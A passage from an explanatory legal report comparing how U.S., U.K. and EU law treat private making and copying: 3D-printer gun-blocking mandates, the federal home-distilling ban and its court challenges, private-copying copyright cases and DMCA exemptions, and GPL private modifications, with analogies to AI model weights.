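| First step | The group reports within a year of convening | The state justice department checks every quarter, from July 2027 at the latest, whether a standard exists |
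| State rules | Within nine months of the report | Within 24 months of finding a standard |
| Ban on selling printers without blocking | One year after the rules | No fixed date |
| What could stop it | The group finds that blocking isn't feasible | ASTM publishes no standard by 1 July 2029 |

If New York uses all the time it has, its steps will take about three years, which would put the ban in 2029. If the working group finds that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules until the group changes its mind. California's timetable is looser. The department can stop looking for a standard if it hasn't found one by the July 2029 cutoff, but if it finds one just before then, it could take until mid-2031 to publish its rules.

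California's bill was originally stricter. In June 2026 it still required the state's justice department to write the performance standards itself and publish a list of approved printers, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) shows. Legislators later replaced this with the wait for an industry standard. They also dropped a proposed crime of disabling the blocking to make guns, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

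Both laws let people keep the printers they already own. California's ban covers selling a printer, offering it for sale or transferring it for payment, so people can keep using an old printer or give it to a friend. The ban also exempts printers used only for film and television props. New York forbids anyone to "sell or deliver" a printer that lacks blocking, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which could include a gift or a second-hand sale. People who hold both gun licences can still buy an unrestricted printer there once the attorney general has verified the licences.

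### Would the blocking work?

Bill Decker, who leads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", even though the association backed both proposals. People can alter a design until it no longer matches the library, or print it somewhere else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that they can also build their own printers from widely available equipment.

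Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search software, says the technology is mature and ready for this use. Physna could profit from a mandate, but his claim is credible for designs that people download and print unchanged. Deliberately disguised parts are harder to recognise.

The mandate could be useful even if it doesn't stop determined makers. Barros Farrar describes supporters as betting that the added difficulty will discourage most people who might otherwise print a gun. It seems more likely to discourage a curious teenager with a shop-bought printer than someone who prints guns to sell and can afford an older machine. Neither mandate is in force, so there are no results to show whether supporters are right.

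False matches may be a bigger problem than they seem. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that the software could mistake a harmless pipe for a gun part, or an S-shaped wall hook for a device that makes a gun fire automatically. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is for a gun part, and that the software wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000. It would then block about 100 harmless jobs for every gun part it caught. A stricter limit on false matches would reduce that number but let more altered gun parts through. Whoever writes the standards in each state will have to choose between these errors.

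The privacy objection depends on where the check happens. If the printer sends each design to a company's server, the company receives people's unpublished or commercially valuable work. New York's law and the California Legislature's *AB 2047* both allow the check to run on hardware or firmware inside the printer, so a manufacturer could avoid sending designs anywhere. New York's working group doesn't have to recommend this, though. The law requires the group to address ways of getting round the blocking but doesn't mention privacy. EFF also objects that the group has no duty to work in public or to protect consumers.

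Barros Farrar also reports the worry that governments or companies could later use the same software to block other things, such as spare parts or objects for political protests. There are no current plans to do this, but it would be much easier once every new printer had a checking system.

### Gun files and model weights

Model weights resemble gun files in some ways. Both let people repeat work someone else has done, and both are hard to take back once many people have a copy. A law on sharing weights would also raise some of the questions that Defense Distributed raised about code.

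The Third Circuit's opinion doesn't discuss AI, but its test gives some indication of whether model weights are speech. Weights look functional, because people can't read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code, and they mostly use weights to make a computer produce something. A researcher who publishes modified weights so that others can check a finding would have a better claim that the weights are speech, because the researcher is communicating with other people.

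Someone who modifies a model and shows it to nobody would have more trouble meeting this test, because there is no recipient. Private-use exemptions usually give the most freedom to people who keep what they make to themselves, but those people may have the weakest free speech claim under this test. They could still invoke other rights, such as privacy.

A more important difference is that a gun file is a set of instructions, while model weights are closer to a finished product. Every gun made from a file takes a printer, material and labour. The milling machine that ATF described took 35 minutes a frame, so it could finish 13 in an eight-hour day, and someone would still have to turn each frame into a gun. Weights need a computer powerful enough to run them, but the owner doesn't have to build anything for each new task and can run several copies with enough computing power.

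Printing also gives a government a point at which to intervene. A gun part needs roughly the right shape to work, so software can check for that shape before anyone has a gun. A similar rule for the tools used to modify AI models would have to rely on something else, because weights have no telltale shape and the same model can write a polite letter or a fraudulent one, depending on what its owner asks for.

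New Jersey's ban on sharing gun design files limits how far a design spreads. A person who obeys it but prints guns illegally can arm others only one gun at a time. A similar ban on sharing AI model weights would do less, because a person running a modified model can affect many strangers without giving anyone a copy.

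## Why does federal law permit home brewing but ban home distilling?

Federal law lets adults make beer and wine at home for their own use, but makes it a felony to distil spirits there, even if only the distiller drinks them. Congress wrote the ban in the 1860s to protect the tax on spirits, which distillers were evading on a huge scale. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether protecting a tax gives Congress the power to forbid home distilling.

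### The brewing allowance

Under section 5053(e) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, any adult may brew beer without paying tax "for personal or family use and not for sale". A household may make up to 100 gallons per calendar year if it has one adult, or 200 if it has two or more. An adult is anyone at least 18 and old enough to buy beer locally. Congress added this exemption in October 1978, and it took effect the following February. A matching exemption covers homemade wine, as the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026) explains.

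The allowance is generous, since 100 gallons a year fills about 1,070 twelve-ounce bottles, or nearly three a day for an adult who lives alone. A household with two or more adults may make 200 gallons in total, so two adults get 100 gallons each but five get only 40.

The cap on gallons makes "personal use" measurable. Homemade guns have no such cap, so officials have to infer the maker's purpose from what the maker does. The count is sometimes a poor guide to purpose, since a person who brews 150 gallons alone and drinks it all has exceeded the limit without supplying anyone else. The ban on sales applies separately, so a brewer who makes only 20 gallons still can't sell any of it. A legislature could similarly cap the computing power a person uses to run an AI model, or the number of copies they run.

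A commercial brewer normally owes tax when beer leaves the brewery. Beer that comes from neither a qualified brewery nor an exempt household is taxed immediately, so a home brewer who is the only adult in a household would owe tax on the 101st gallon, the first over the cap, as soon as it was made. But officials don't routinely measure what people brew at home, so the cap probably matters most when a brewer has already attracted attention, for example by selling beer.

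TTB lets home brewers take their beer to tastings and contests, and it lets the owner of a commercial brewery take beer home untaxed, up to the same household limits. The exemption therefore depends on the amount of beer and what people do with it, rather than where they made it. Corporations and associations can't use the exemption, according to TTB, so a brewing club presumably has to rely on its members' household allowances. State and local governments can set stricter rules.

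### The distilling ban

Federal law forbids setting up a plant for making spirits in a house, in a shed, yard or enclosure connected with one, on a boat, or on premises where people make beer or wine or sell liquor. Anyone who uses a still in a forbidden place, or possesses one there intending to use it, can get up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. There is no exception for small amounts, and offering to pay the tax doesn't make home distilling legal, because the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau will not consider a permit to distil drinks at a residence.

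People who distil elsewhere need a permit and must register their stills. They also have to put up a sign, give federal officers keys and let them in at any hour. They owe $13.50 in tax on each gallon of 100-proof spirit (50% alcohol) from the moment it exists.

Congress passed the first version of the rule on where stills may be located in July 1866 and a broader one in 1868. Between the two, a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the country escaped tax. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer (2026), the government's top Supreme Court lawyer, relies heavily on this history. In 1866 the Treasury Secretary reported "great numbers of small stills" hidden in the attics and cellars of large cities, and a witness told the committee about one in the cellar of a house. James Garfield, later president, argued for banning stills from breweries because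 a small one was easy to hide among the machinery.

Congress banned distilling in homes because homes were hard to inspect. This reverses the usual argument for leaving homes alone. Mill thought the state should sometimes tolerate a private act because policing it would do more harm than the act itself.

A ban makes a case easier to prove once officers find a still, because they don't have to work out how much spirit it produced or whether anyone paid tax on it. It doesn't make a hidden still easier to find, but it does let officials act on a purchase. In 2014 TTB warned a Texan named Scott McNutt that he could face prosecution, after learning that he might have bought a still.

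There is little evidence that home stills caused much of the evasion. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, 2026) points out that the committee's report mainly described fraud by large commercial distillers. The tax was then $2 a gallon, more than the spirits sold for, and distillers found it cheaper to bribe revenue officers than to pay it. Two tax inspectors told the committee that they had never found an illegal still in a house. Alt and colleagues represent a man who wants to distil at home, so they have picked the testimony that helps him. Even so, the seven-eighths estimate covers all spirits and doesn't show how much came from homes.

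The dates also weaken the estimate as a justification. The committee was describing evasion under the law as it stood in 1867, when the first home-distilling ban was already in force, so its figure can't have prompted that ban. The figure also suggests that evasion was still rampant months later.

Alt and colleagues suggest that temperance was another motive. The representative who introduced the home-distilling ban did not explain it, but he came from Massachusetts, where the temperance movement was strong. A member's home state is weak evidence of what Congress wanted, though. In 1884 the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had adopted the rules on making and storing spirits solely to secure the tax.

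### Two appeals courts disagree

McNutt sued in 2023 with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members. He already had a permit to distil fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house, and wanted to distil alcohol he could drink. A few weeks later John Ream, an aerospace engineer who had opened a brewery in Ohio, filed a similar suit. He planned to buy a five-gallon still, make whiskey for himself and his wife, and pay the tax.

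Both cases depended on the limits of federal power. The two appeals courts agreed that the taxing power lets Congress demand money but doesn't by itself let it ban distilling. The government therefore relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which allows Congress to pass laws that help it carry out its other powers. Under an 1819 Supreme Court decision, *McCulloch v. Maryland*, such a law must be "plainly adapted" to a legitimate end.

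On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the ban fails this test. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the ban reduces revenue because it stops people from making spirits that Congress could tax. If the government licensed home distillers instead, it could punish those who didn't pay the tax, just as it punishes commercial distillers. Jones also mentioned the 1867 report's idea of taxing a still's capacity so that officials wouldn't have to measure its output.

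Jones also worried that if Congress can ban an activity because people might hide taxable income or goods at home, as the government's theory implied, it could ban home businesses or remote work. A federal judge in Texas later took a similarly narrow view of the taxing power in the case about silencers and the National Firearms Act, but Congress had cut the tax on those weapons to zero, whereas the spirits tax still raises billions of dollars a year.

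Eleven days after *McNutt*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury, et al* (Kethledge, 2026). Judge Kethledge accepted that the ban stops Ream from making whiskey and paying tax on it, but he thought Congress could also consider the ban's effect on other people. For each home distiller who pays the tax, many others might not, and people who can't make their own spirits may buy taxed ones. A house is also legally and practically harder for officers to search than a distillery. Ream had offered to pay the tax, but he had not offered to hand over keys to his home or put up a sign.

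Kethledge answered the worry about remote work by saying that his ruling depended on facts specific to alcohol. Americans had been evading liquor taxes since before the Constitution, and Congress had heard a month of testimony before it passed the 1868 act. He considered that very different from taxing bread and then banning home baking because home bakers might not pay the tax.

Jones had also relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869) in striking down the distilling ban. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a federal ban on selling certain lamp oils, which the government had argued would increase sales of other oils that Congress taxed. Jones saw the ban on home distilling as similar. Sauer replies in the government's petition that the banned oils were untaxed, whereas Congress taxes every kind of spirit. He adds that the *Dewitt* court distinguished rules on distilling from the ban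 on oils.

The Sixth Circuit has the better argument on whether the ban could help collect the tax. Jones's point about lost revenue assumes that home distillers would pay, and any licensing rule deters some people from doing something taxable. Ilya Somin, a law professor who thinks the ban is unconstitutional, also doubts this part of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, noting that *McCulloch* treats a law as "necessary" if it is merely useful or convenient (Somin 2026, *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*). He agrees with Jones that the ban is not "proper", because a power to forbid whatever might hide taxable activity would be too large. This objection is harder to answer, because Kethledge's limit depends on an unusual history of evasion, and another court could find a similar history for some other product.

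For now, whether the ban applies depends partly on where a person lives and whether they belong to the association. The order in *McNutt* protects the plaintiffs and the association's members. Husch Blackwell describes the ban as unenforceable throughout the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), but it remains valid in the Sixth Circuit's four states.

The government asked the Supreme Court to review *McNutt* in August 2026, and the Court agreed on 19 October. It had not ruled by early December. *Could you soon make your own moonshine?* (Scribner, 2026) explains that even if McNutt wins, hobbyists may not be able to start distilling straight away. Federal rules on permits, registration and tax would remain, and states could pass their own bans. West Virginia already allows some home distilling, but its law can't override the federal one.

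### Wheat, cannabis and aggregation

Congress might have a stronger basis for the ban in its power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have upheld similar laws by accepting the argument that many people's private activity, taken together, can affect interstate commerce, though it seems odd to apply that power to whiskey made and drunk at home.

The leading case is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). A farmer was penalized for growing more wheat than a federal quota allowed, although he used the extra on his own farm. The government was trying to raise wheat prices by limiting supply. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't need to buy any, so if many farmers did the same, demand would fall and the quota would do less to raise prices. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty for that reason, even though one farm made almost no difference to the price.

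Alt and colleagues stress two limits on *Wickard*. The Court had a detailed summary of the wheat industry that both sides had agreed on, so it had some basis for finding that wheat used on farms affected the market. The quota also exempted small producers, at one time those growing fewer than 200 bushels, or about six tons. Like the brewing allowance, the exemption used a quantity to separate people the government wanted to regulate from those it could ignore.

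*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) went further. California allowed patients to grow cannabis for medical use, but federal law banned it. The Supreme Court held that Congress could apply its ban to cannabis that people grew at home and never sold. Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that exempting home growers would undermine its control of the national market, so the government didn't have to prove that they actually affected that market.

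The Court distinguished *Lopez*, the case about a gun at a school, by treating growing cannabis as economic activity, which it defined as producing, distributing or consuming commodities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that there was no evidence that patients growing their own cannabis noticeably affected the illegal market. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the ruling would let Congress regulate almost anything.

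Whiskey is a commodity, and people who make their own may buy less from shops. Under *Raich*, Congress could therefore probably use its commerce power to ban home distilling even if nobody evaded the tax. Somin concedes this, though he argues that the Court decided *Raich* wrongly. The trial judge in *McNutt* ruled that the commerce power didn't support the ban. The government did not contest that ruling on appeal, so the Fifth Circuit treated the commerce power argument as forfeited and didn't decide it.

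The Sixth Circuit didn't decide the question either, because it upheld the ban on other grounds. The government has since dropped the argument in both cases. Ream's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overrule or narrow *Raich*, but in its *McNutt* petition the government asks only whether the ban is a necessary and proper way to collect the tax. If the Court strikes down the ban on that ground, Congress could try to pass it again under the commerce power.

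The aggregation doctrine doesn't explain why Congress treats beer and whiskey differently. Beer is a commodity too, and millions of gallons of home brew could affect commercial sales. Under the doctrine, Congress may regulate small private acts because of their combined effect on commerce, but it doesn't have to.

### Tax, concealment and danger

Tax is the best-documented reason for the difference. The location rule is part of the tax code, and the Treasury can allow distilling at some other business premises if it finds that this won't "jeopardize the revenue". But Congress also taxes beer, so taxation alone can't fully explain the difference. Spirits also had a long record of tax evasion and, in the 1860s, a tax so high that evading it was very profitable.

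It is far less clear that the ban protects much revenue today. Ten gallons of 100-proof whiskey would carry $135 in tax. Ream claimed that the Treasury had sent warning letters to 8,136 other home distillers. If each of them made ten gallons a year and paid no tax, the government would lose about $1.1 million a year, a tiny part of what the tax raises. The loss could be larger if legalisation attracted many more people or some of them sold what they made. Neither court had an estimate of how many would.

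Concealment is a plausible reason for banning home distilling, but a brewer can hide 300 gallons of beer in a cellar as easily as a distiller can hide a small still, and Congress permits home brewing anyway. It seems to have decided that hidden beer costs the government too little to worry about. Jones thought officials had become better at investigating home distilling since the nineteenth century, while Kethledge saw no reason to think the ban had become unnecessary, but neither cited figures.

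Physical danger might seem the most obvious reason. Scribner notes that distilling can involve fire hazards and dangerous contamination. Contamination mainly threatens whoever drinks the spirits, but a fire can spread to the neighbours, so the risk isn't entirely private.

However, there is little sign that the federal ban exists because distilling is dangerous. The government defends it as a tax measure, and neither appeals court relied on safety. The ban applies to a yard connected with a house even if the still is a safe distance from every building. McNutt could legally run a still in his shed to make fuel, although the Fifth Circuit described the process for making drinkable spirits as virtually the same. Safety would better justify a state law, because states don't need to connect their rules to a federal tax.

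Federal prosecutors have paid little attention to people who distil only for themselves. According to Judge Andre Mathis's dissent in *Ream*, the most recent conviction Ream could find under the home-distilling offence was more than 50 years old. A joint federal operation with Florida police in 2014 led to the arrest of eight home distillers, but no federal charges. The only recent federal indictment Ream cited was of a couple who had allegedly sold their spirits, and they were charged with other distilling offences. Kethledge suggested that there may be few cases because the threat of prison makes people obey the ban. It is also possible that prosecutors mostly leave private distillers alone until they start selling, even though Congress never exempted private distilling.

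## What does copyright law allow people to copy and alter in private?

American copyright law has no general exemption for private use. A copyright owner has exclusive rights to copy and adapt a work, and both rights apply even to what people do in private. The owner's rights to distribute, perform and display the work cover only public acts. A person can therefore sing a song in the kitchen without permission but needs a legal exception to copy a CD of it. Congress and the courts have made several exceptions for home copying, which generally no longer apply once the person shares the copies.

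### Recording a programme to watch later

The leading U.S. case on home copying is the Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), about an early video recorder called the Betamax. Universal and Disney argued that people who taped the studios' programmes infringed copyright, and that Sony was responsible because it sold them the machines. The studios wanted damages from Sony and an end to sales of the recorder, but asked for nothing from the people who did the taping.

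Sony won by five votes to four. The Court held that taping a free broadcast at home to watch it later, which it called time-shifting, is fair use. Fair use is a flexible defence in which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the person copied and the effect on the work's market.

Betamax owners copied whole programmes, which would normally count against them. But broadcasters had invited them to watch those programmes in full for free, and they weren't making money from the tapes. The decision therefore depended largely on market harm. The Court said that anyone challenging a noncommercial use must show that it is harmful, or that it would hurt the market "if it should become widespread". The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and couldn't show that any was likely. In Sony's survey, 81.9% of owners watched at least as much ordinary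 television as before they bought the machine.

Under this test, a court has to consider what would happen if millions of people did the same thing, because one person's tape hardly affects a studio's income. The farmer in *Wickard v. Filburn* lost under similar reasoning, but the Betamax owners won because the studios couldn't show that widespread time-shifting would hurt them.

The law professor Laurence Tribe told Congress that not selling the tapes did not make home taping innocent, since a jewel thief who wears the jewels instead of selling them is still a thief. The Court answered that a thief deprives the owner of the jewels, while someone who tapes a programme leaves the studio with everything it had. The studio loses money only if the tape replaces a purchase or a viewing it would have been paid for.

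The ruling didn't cover tapes passed to other people or recordings from pay television, because nobody in the case had raised those issues. The Court also didn't decide whether it was fair use to build up a library of tapes, as many owners were doing.

The Court protected Sony as well as its customers. It borrowed a rule from patent law that lets a company sell a product some buyers will misuse, as long as the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was one such use. Some programme owners also welcomed taping, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. Universal and Disney together supplied well under 10% of television programming, so a ban would have let them deprive viewers of a machine that other producers were happy for them to use.

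### A levy in exchange for immunity

The studios had told the Supreme Court that they would accept a continuing royalty on video recorders instead of a ban. The Court refused, but Congress adopted a similar idea for music in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies were worried about digital recorders because a digital copy, and any copy made from it, sounds as good as the original.

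Under the Act, copyright owners can't sue consumers for using covered equipment to record music noncommercially, or sue companies for making and selling the equipment (U.S. Code, *Title 17—Copyrights*, section 1008). In return, companies that make or import digital recorders pay a levy of 2% of each device's "transfer price", roughly its wholesale price, and 3% on blank digital media. The money goes to musicians, songwriters, record companies and music publishers.

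The recorders must also include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*. The system marks each digital copy so that other recorders won't copy it. Someone who owns a CD can still make copies for ten relatives, but the relatives can't make digital copies of those. Without the control, if each relative made ten copies, there would be 100 more, and the next round would add 1,000. Like the New York and California laws on 3D printers, this rule regulates the tool, and it limits how far copies spread without anyone inspecting homes.

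In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from computer hard drives, which the Act doesn't treat as music recordings. The Rio's maker therefore owed no levy and didn't have to add the copying control. Home copying then moved to computers, where the Act's conditions didn't apply.

### Compensation in Europe

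A 2001 European Union directive lets member states allow individuals to copy works for private, noncommercial use if copyright owners receive "fair compensation". States that adopt this exception usually fund the compensation with levies on products such as blank discs, phones and hard drives.

The compensation is supposed to reflect the harm that private copying causes. In *Padawan* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country can charge a levy on equipment sold to individuals without proving that any particular buyer copies anything, because the buyer could use it to make copies. The country can't charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses buy for purposes other than private copying. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the court held that the exception doesn't cover copies made from an illegal source, so someone who downloads a pirated film can't rely on it even if they keep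 the film private.

The United Kingdom, then an EU member, tried to allow private copying without a levy. From 1 October 2014, people could copy music, films and books they had lawfully acquired, for example by transferring a CD to a laptop or storing a backup online. They couldn't give the copies to friends, or keep them after giving away the original. The government argued that no compensation was necessary because the harm was minimal, since sellers already knew that customers made such copies and could include this in the price.

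Three music industry bodies, including the Musicians' Union, challenged the exception. In June 2015 a High Court judge accepted that a country need not compensate rights holders if the harm to them was minimal, but found that the government's evidence didn't show that it was. The judge quashed the exception in July, less than ten months after it took effect, and copying a CD to one's own laptop became an infringement again.

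The British exception was stricter than the American immunity in some ways, since it let people copy only from their own lawful copies. It failed because the government couldn't justify leaving copyright owners unpaid, and neither side had to argue about danger to the public.

### When home copies reach everyone

Until the late 1990s, someone who copied music at home could usually share it only with people they knew. Napster, launched in 1999, removed that limit. Users kept music files on their own computers, and Napster's central index listed where other users could find them. Millions of strangers could now download a file that someone had copied for private use, directly from that person's hard drive.

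Record companies sued Napster, which argued that its users were doing much the same as Betamax owners. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2001, reasoning that someone who tapes a programme or moves music to a portable player makes the copy available only to themselves, whereas Napster's users were also distributing their copies to the public. The court upheld findings that file sharing reduced CD sales among college students and made it harder for record companies to start selling downloads.

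Keeping a download private didn't make it lawful either. Cecilia Gonzalez downloaded more than 1,000 songs and said she was sampling music to decide what to buy. In 2005 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld an award of $22,500 for 30 songs she had kept without buying them. The court considered a kept download a direct substitute for a purchased song, so Gonzalez could cause the kind of loss that copyright law is meant to prevent without sharing anything.

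Companies then designed software that let users find each other's files without a central index. Two of them, Grokster and StreamCast, argued that they, like Sony, weren't liable because people could also use their software to share files lawfully. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. As evidence of that aim, the Court noted that both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more.

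### Liability for supplying the service

Internet access has even more general uses than file-sharing software. Cox Communications received more than 163,000 notices that its customers were infringing copyright. Music companies accused Cox of keeping repeat infringers connected to protect its subscription income while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

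An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but still held the internet provider Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on liability. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe.

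All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined the main opinion (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would not have ruled out other forms of liability. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling overturned decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge of infringement as enough for liability.

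The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Napster relied partly on the fact that Napster knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked them. A court would now have to find that Napster encouraged infringement or designed its service for it. That might not be difficult, because as much as 87% of the files on Napster may have been copyrighted.

Federal gun law is stricter with suppliers, since its rules on pistol kits apply whatever the seller intends.

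### Altering a work at home

Copyright owners also control adaptations, such as translations, sequels and new versions of software. In principle this right covers even adaptations that people make and keep at home, but American courts and Congress have given private users some freedom.

In 1992 the Ninth Circuit considered the Game Genie, a device that let people change Nintendo games as they played, for example by giving a character extra lives. The device made no permanent copy of the altered game. The court held that players weren't creating an infringing adaptation, and that even if they had been, altering a game they owned for their own enjoyment would have been fair use.

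Six years later the same court reached a different result in a case involving Micro Star, which had collected 300 player-made levels for the game *Duke Nukem 3D* and sold them on a CD. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for arranging it. The court still considered the levels unauthorised sequels. The game's publisher had let players build levels and share them for free, but not sell them.

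Congress drew a similar line between private use and distribution for software. Section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it when this is an essential step in using it on a machine, but the owner needs the copyright holder's permission to transfer the adapted version. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), an appeals court read the section broadly and allowed a company to fix bugs in programs a consultant had written for it and add features to them.

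Section 117 may not apply to private modification of an AI model, although it looks like a close precedent. It covers computer programs, and it is unsettled whether model weights are programs, or whether copyright protects them at all. It also covers only people who own their copy, and software companies often say that customers only have a licence. The question seldom arises, because developers of open-weight models usually permit modification in their licences. Some software licences impose duties on people who run a modified version for others over a network, even if they never distribute a copy.

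### Breaking a digital lock

In 1998, Congress gave copyright owners another kind of protection through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which added section 1201 to copyright law. The section concerns digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. It covers both breaking a lock and supplying tools to break one, and it distinguishes locks that control access to a work from locks that control copying.

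| | Lock that controls access | Lock that controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the lock | Illegal unless an exemption applies | Not illegal under section 1201, though the copy may infringe copyright |
| Making or supplying a tool to break it | Illegal, with a few exceptions in the statute | Illegal, with a few exceptions in the statute |

The ban on breaking access locks has no general exemption for private use, so it applies even at home. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the ban wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Someone who unlocks a disc only to watch it at home might be sued but would not face prison.

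The tool bans cover any device, program or service that is designed mainly to break locks, has little commercial use for anything else, or is marketed for breaking them. This is stricter than the rule that protected Sony, because a tool designed mainly to break locks can be illegal even if it has many lawful uses. The court upheld these bans in *Corley*.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt people from the ban on breaking access locks if they need to break one for a lawful use. Petitioners have to show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder such uses over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). Each exemption covers a particular class of works and expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

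Some 3D printers are locked to accept only the manufacturer's printing material, and one exemption lets owners bypass that lock to use another company's material. Weinberg reports in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) that nobody opposed his request to renew the exemption, and that the Copyright Office announced in October that it intended to renew it. The exemption covers only the use of other materials, so it wouldn't let an owner remove software that blocks the printing of gun parts.

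An owner who writes a program that unlocks the printer can't rely on the exemption to post it online, even if everyone who downloads it has the same printer and the same right to unlock it. Congress made these three-year exemptions a defence only to the ban on breaking access locks, not to the separate ban on supplying tools. The tool ban also covers manufacturing, so it is debatable whether owners may write such a program even for themselves.

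This kind of exemption is most useful to people who can break the lock themselves. Congress had a reason to keep the tool ban, since a program posted for lawful users also works for everyone else. But the ban leaves many people with a right they can't easily use. In 2014, Congress partly solved this problem for mobile phones by letting owners ask someone else to unlock them.

The locks can also undo freedoms that people had with older equipment. When the anime service Funimation closed in 2024, customers lost the digital copies that had come with their DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The films are still on the discs, but breaking the encryption to make a replacement is illegal. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that a petition now before the Copyright Office would let disc owners make replacement copies for personal use. People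 who taped films from free television in 1984 needed no such exemption.

### AI researchers ask for an exemption

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including whether they produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported the request. The Librarian of Congress refused it on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office at the time.

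Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service even if the researcher hasn't broken a digital lock, and an exemption wouldn't prevent that.

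The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that although the Office refused the exemption, it clarified that common techniques for testing AI systems don't by themselves violate section 1201. Researchers who use only those techniques don't need an exemption from section 1201, although they may still need protection from other laws.

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office has received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and has grouped the proposals for new or wider ones into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

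Section 1201 matters less to someone who modifies an open-weight model at home, because the developer has already published the weights and there is usually no access lock to break. Training a model to refuse harmful requests affects what it writes but doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying the file, so a person who removes the refusals by fine-tuning is probably not breaking a digital lock.

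### Lost sales and other harms

Copyright law treats private copying leniently mainly because the harm is financial. Someone who copies a film and keeps it costs the studio at most what they would have paid for it. If they upload it, the studio can lose thousands of sales. Whether someone distributes copies is therefore a good guide to how much damage they do.

The line between private use and distribution is a much worse guide for guns and modified AI models than for copyrighted works, because a gun or model can harm strangers even if its maker never shares it.

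Governments also have more options when the harm is financial. A levy of a few dollars on each recorder can compensate musicians for copying that nobody observes, whereas a levy on milling machines couldn't make up for people being shot with homemade guns. Copyright owners can also wait to see whether a new technology hurts them and then ask for damages or a change in the law. When the Supreme Court made the studios prove that the Betamax was likely to harm them, they stood to lose some revenue if the Court was wrong. A legislature has less reason to demand such proof when the first serious misuse could kill people.

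## How have rules treated private things whose effects reach strangers?

Some things can affect strangers even if their maker never distributes them. A company can change a program and run it on a server that millions of people use, and a home-made transmitter can interfere with a neighbour's radio reception. A rule that covered only distribution would miss both, so several rule-makers have made duties apply when something else happens, such as when a stranger uses the program or an aircraft takes off.

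### Private changes to free software

The Free Software Foundation campaigns for software that users can run, study, change and share. Its GNU General Public License (GPL) lets users do all four, but anyone who passes on a modified version must also provide its source code and license it under the GPL, a condition called copyleft.

People who keep their modified version to themselves have no such duty. Version 3 of the GPL lets them make and run programs "that you do not convey, without conditions". Conveying a program means letting other people make or receive copies. The Foundation thinks users should be free to make changes for their own work or play "without even mentioning that they exist". The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2018), in *Private Changes in Free Software Copyleft Licenses*, counts this as a fifth freedom on top of the Foundation's official four.

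The Foundation extends this freedom to organisations, so a company can use its own version internally without releasing it. Version 3 also lets the company send a copy to a contractor who works on it only for that company. Version 2 used the word "distribute" without defining it, and Mitchell points out that this could include passing copies around an office. The company might then owe its own employees the source code and a licence to share it. So it isn't always clear whether an organisation has distributed something it made.

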